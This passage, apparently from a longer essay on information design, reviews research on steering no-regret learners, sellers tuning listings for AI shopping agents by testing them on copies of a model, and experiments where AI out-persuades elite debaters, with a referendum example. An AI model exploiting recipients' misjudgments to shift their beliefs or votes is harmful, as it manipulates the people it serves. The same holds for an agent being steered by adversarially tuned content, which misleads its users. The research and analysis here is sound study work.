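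When an adviser wants to maximize its recipients' total payoff, Nachbar and Xu's limit on the gain over full disclosure also limits how much computing power can add. An adviser that can't compute the best rule can disclose everything instead, giving up no more than that limited gain. Recipients have no similar guarantee when the adviser has other goals.

### Recipients that learn by trial

Many AI agents learn what to do from the rewards they receive, without calculating what a message implies. Game theorists measure how well such a learner does by its regret. If the learner takes action x_t in round t and u_t(x) is what action x would have earned in that round, its regret after T rounds is

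R(T) = max over x of Σ u_t(x) − Σ u_t(x_t).

A learner's regret, R(T), is the gap between what it earned over T rounds and what it could have earned by taking the single best action every time. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round, R(T)/T, falls to zero as T grows.

Low regret can replace the assumption that recipients know the adviser's rule. Suppose the single firm from the first example learns by trial and error, with regret of at most R(T) over T rounds. If it invests in G rounds when the state is good and B rounds when it is bad, it earns 0.5G − B. It would have earned 0 by never investing, so B can't exceed 0.5G + R(T). About half the states are good, so G is at most about T/2, and the firm invests in at most about 75% of rounds, plus a share that shrinks to zero as T grows. This is the same limit as for a firm that understands the rule, and it holds even if the adviser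 doesn't commit to a rule or keeps changing its rule.

The adviser also has to leave the firm a larger gain when the firm learns from experience whether to follow the advice. Suppose the adviser recommends investment in every good state and 49% of bad ones. The firm gains so little by following this advice that it would need about 44,000 recommendations to see a gain of two standard errors. If the adviser recommended investment in only 40% of bad states, the firm would need about 360. To gain the firm's trust within a reasonable time, the adviser therefore has to accept investment in about 70% of rounds instead of 75%, and the firm earns 0.05 per round instead of almost nothing.

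Low regret doesn't protect the two firms that damage each other by investing, because regret compares a learner's payoff only with what the learner could have earned by changing its own actions.

*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies when an adviser can get two no-regret learners to invest in almost every round. The adviser sends public signals and may also pay the players. Each player keeps separate estimates for each signal, so it learns from experience what each one means. In the paper's game, a player that invests alone earns a small positive amount z. If both invest, each earns more than z in the good state and less than z in the bad one.

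If investing together is still profitable in the bad state, investing is the best action whatever happens, and the learners will learn to invest without help. Otherwise, signals alone may not get them to invest. Suppose z is 0.2, the two states are equally likely, and joint investment earns each player 0.5 in the good state but loses each player 1 in the bad one. Players who always invested would lose 0.25 per round on average, whatever signals they received. Staying out earns 0, so their regret would grow by 0.25 per round, and no-regret learners would not keep investing every round.

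The adviser then has to pay the players. Yorulmaz and colleagues show that in some games, even signals combined with payments that shrink to zero on average are not enough, so the adviser has to keep paying in every round. In this example, paying each player slightly more than 0.25 would be enough if the players learned nothing about the state. The paper's own scheme makes investing worthwhile in each state separately, which would take a payment of more than 1.

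This is a demanding target, because the adviser wants investment in every state. According to Yorulmaz and colleagues, earlier work by Zhang and coauthors found that signals and vanishing payments together can steer learners to any Bayes correlated equilibrium. The temporary payments help determine which equilibrium the learners reach. If two firms were stuck in the equilibrium where neither invests, the adviser could pay them to start investing, then reduce the payments as each firm learned that the other was investing. The adviser needs permanent payments only for an outcome that the players would abandon once the payments stopped.

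Signals can also make steering faster. Yorulmaz and colleagues add a round of signalling before the repeated game so the players begin closer to the target. In simulations with 50 runs per setting, learners that started this way reached the target sooner than those that started at random. The speedup is a constant factor, and the adviser still had to pay. In one setting, each player lost 0.36 from joint investment in the bad state, and the payment was 0.60.

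### AI agents as recipients

An AI agent may be easier to steer than a person because an adviser can sometimes run a copy of it. If a shopping agent uses a publicly available model, a seller can test thousands of product descriptions on that model before publishing one. Unlike Li and Lin's customer, the agent can't punish the seller for this testing or disguise its responses unless its developer has prepared it to.

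*Mecha-nudges for Machines* searches over six million product listings on the online marketplace Etsy for signs that sellers have already adapted to AI agents. The researchers used GPT-5-mini as a stand-in for ChatGPT and had it decide whether to select each product. They then trained one model to predict these decisions from the listing text and another to predict them without it. The difference in the two models' accuracy, in bits, measures how much information in the text a machine can use to make this decision.

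After ChatGPT's release, this measure rose by 0.143 bits, over 40% of the largest possible rise. A study with human readers found little or no change in the information people could use. The measure did not rise in a comparison set of regulated texts, or in categories such as art, where buyers dislike signs of AI. Listings with more machine-usable information had more reviews, a rough indicator of sales, but only after ChatGPT's release.

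The data are observational, so they can't show that sellers were trying to influence AI agents. Some sellers may have copied successful listings. A rise in the measure means only that the text determines the agent's decision more fully, which could make rejections clearer as well as selections. The paper cites experiments by Cherep and coauthors in which agents based on language models responded more strongly than people to nudges designed for people. These experiments are more direct evidence that the way options are presented can steer agents, but the agents in them chose separately.

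### Recipients who misjudge evidence

The limits on influence for a single firm came from the condition that correctly updated beliefs average out to the prior. The beliefs of a recipient who misjudges evidence don't have to meet this condition, so framing and persuasiveness can move them in one direction on average. Simulation makes such misjudgments easier to exploit because it predicts what the recipient will do, even when that is a mistake. Harris and colleagues note that their results also cover recipients who act on false news as if it were true.

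Naive recipients, who take the adviser's choice of features at face value, can also be easier to plan for. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* finds that computing the best selection of features is tractable for them if the number of features is fixed, but NP-hard for recipients who ask why the adviser chose those features. A policy that is ideal for recipients who ask why can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones, so the adviser has to know which kind it has.

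Withholding information can help naive recipients, even though a single recipient who updates correctly never gains from knowing less. The paper tests this on survey data for about 1,500 homes in the Minneapolis–St. Paul area. A simple algorithm chose up to ten features to highlight for each home. This cut the simulated recipient's loss by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home, and it also did better than showing all 43 available features. The adviser in this test shared the recipient's goal, but an adviser with other goals would have the same freedom to choose what a naive recipient sees.

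### How persuasive current systems are

The most direct measurements come from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

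The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters chose the proposals they expected to argue best, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after two four-hour coaching sessions. They had practised against the AI, seen how well each of their earlier conversations had worked and read what the AI would have said in their place.

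| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI therefore moved people by about 13 or 14 points. Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. No individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI. Coaching led the debaters to write longer messages and make 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their one-point gain in persuasiveness was not statistically significant.

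Most of the AI's lead seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds per reply, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's lead was also smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points).

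In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children. It therefore influenced people's actions as well as their stated opinions.

These shifts alone don't prove that people misjudged the evidence, because the debaters had picked proposals that were easy to argue for, and someone who hears many good facts in favour of a proposal has reason to support it more. A stronger test would have the AI argue for and against the same factual claim with different people. Recipients who update correctly move towards the truth on average, so an adviser that could reliably move people towards whichever side it argued would be exploiting their mistakes.

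### From one listener to a group

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, each participant talked to one persuader, and nobody's payoff depended on what other participants did. When a group's result is just the sum of separate choices, as with donations, persuading people one at a time is enough to change it. A large referendum is similar if voters back the side they prefer. Suppose 45% of voters support a proposal, and a campaign's AI talks to a quarter of the voters who oppose it. If 48% of those switch sides and don't switch back before the vote, support rises to 51.6% and the proposal passes. At the rates for human persuaders, support would reach at most 49.7%.

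But if the opposing campaign uses an equally persuasive AI on a quarter of the supporters, support ends at 46.2%. The experiments did not test persuaders against each other in this way, and they measured attitudes right after the conversation. A campaign with much better access to AI could gain a decisive advantage, while two equally equipped campaigns might largely offset each other's effects.

When recipients' choices depend on each other, the adviser also has to influence what each one expects the others to do. Suppose an AI spoke separately to the two firms with complementary investments and persuaded each that the good state was 60% likely. As before, each firm would invest only if it expected the other to, so the AI would also have to convince each firm that the other would invest.

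The persuaders in the experiments pushed everyone the same way, but the app has to convince different drivers of different things. Convincing them all that road A is clear wouldn't shorten their trips.

Persuasiveness and information design could still reinforce each other. If accidents happen on only 5% of days, drivers who understand the app's rule will follow it only if the app sends at least 77% of them to road A on clear days, which makes the average travel time 0.82. An app that drivers trusted without question could send only half of them there and lower the average to 0.75. The same trust would let an app with worse aims send drivers anywhere, as long as they didn't compare their travel times.
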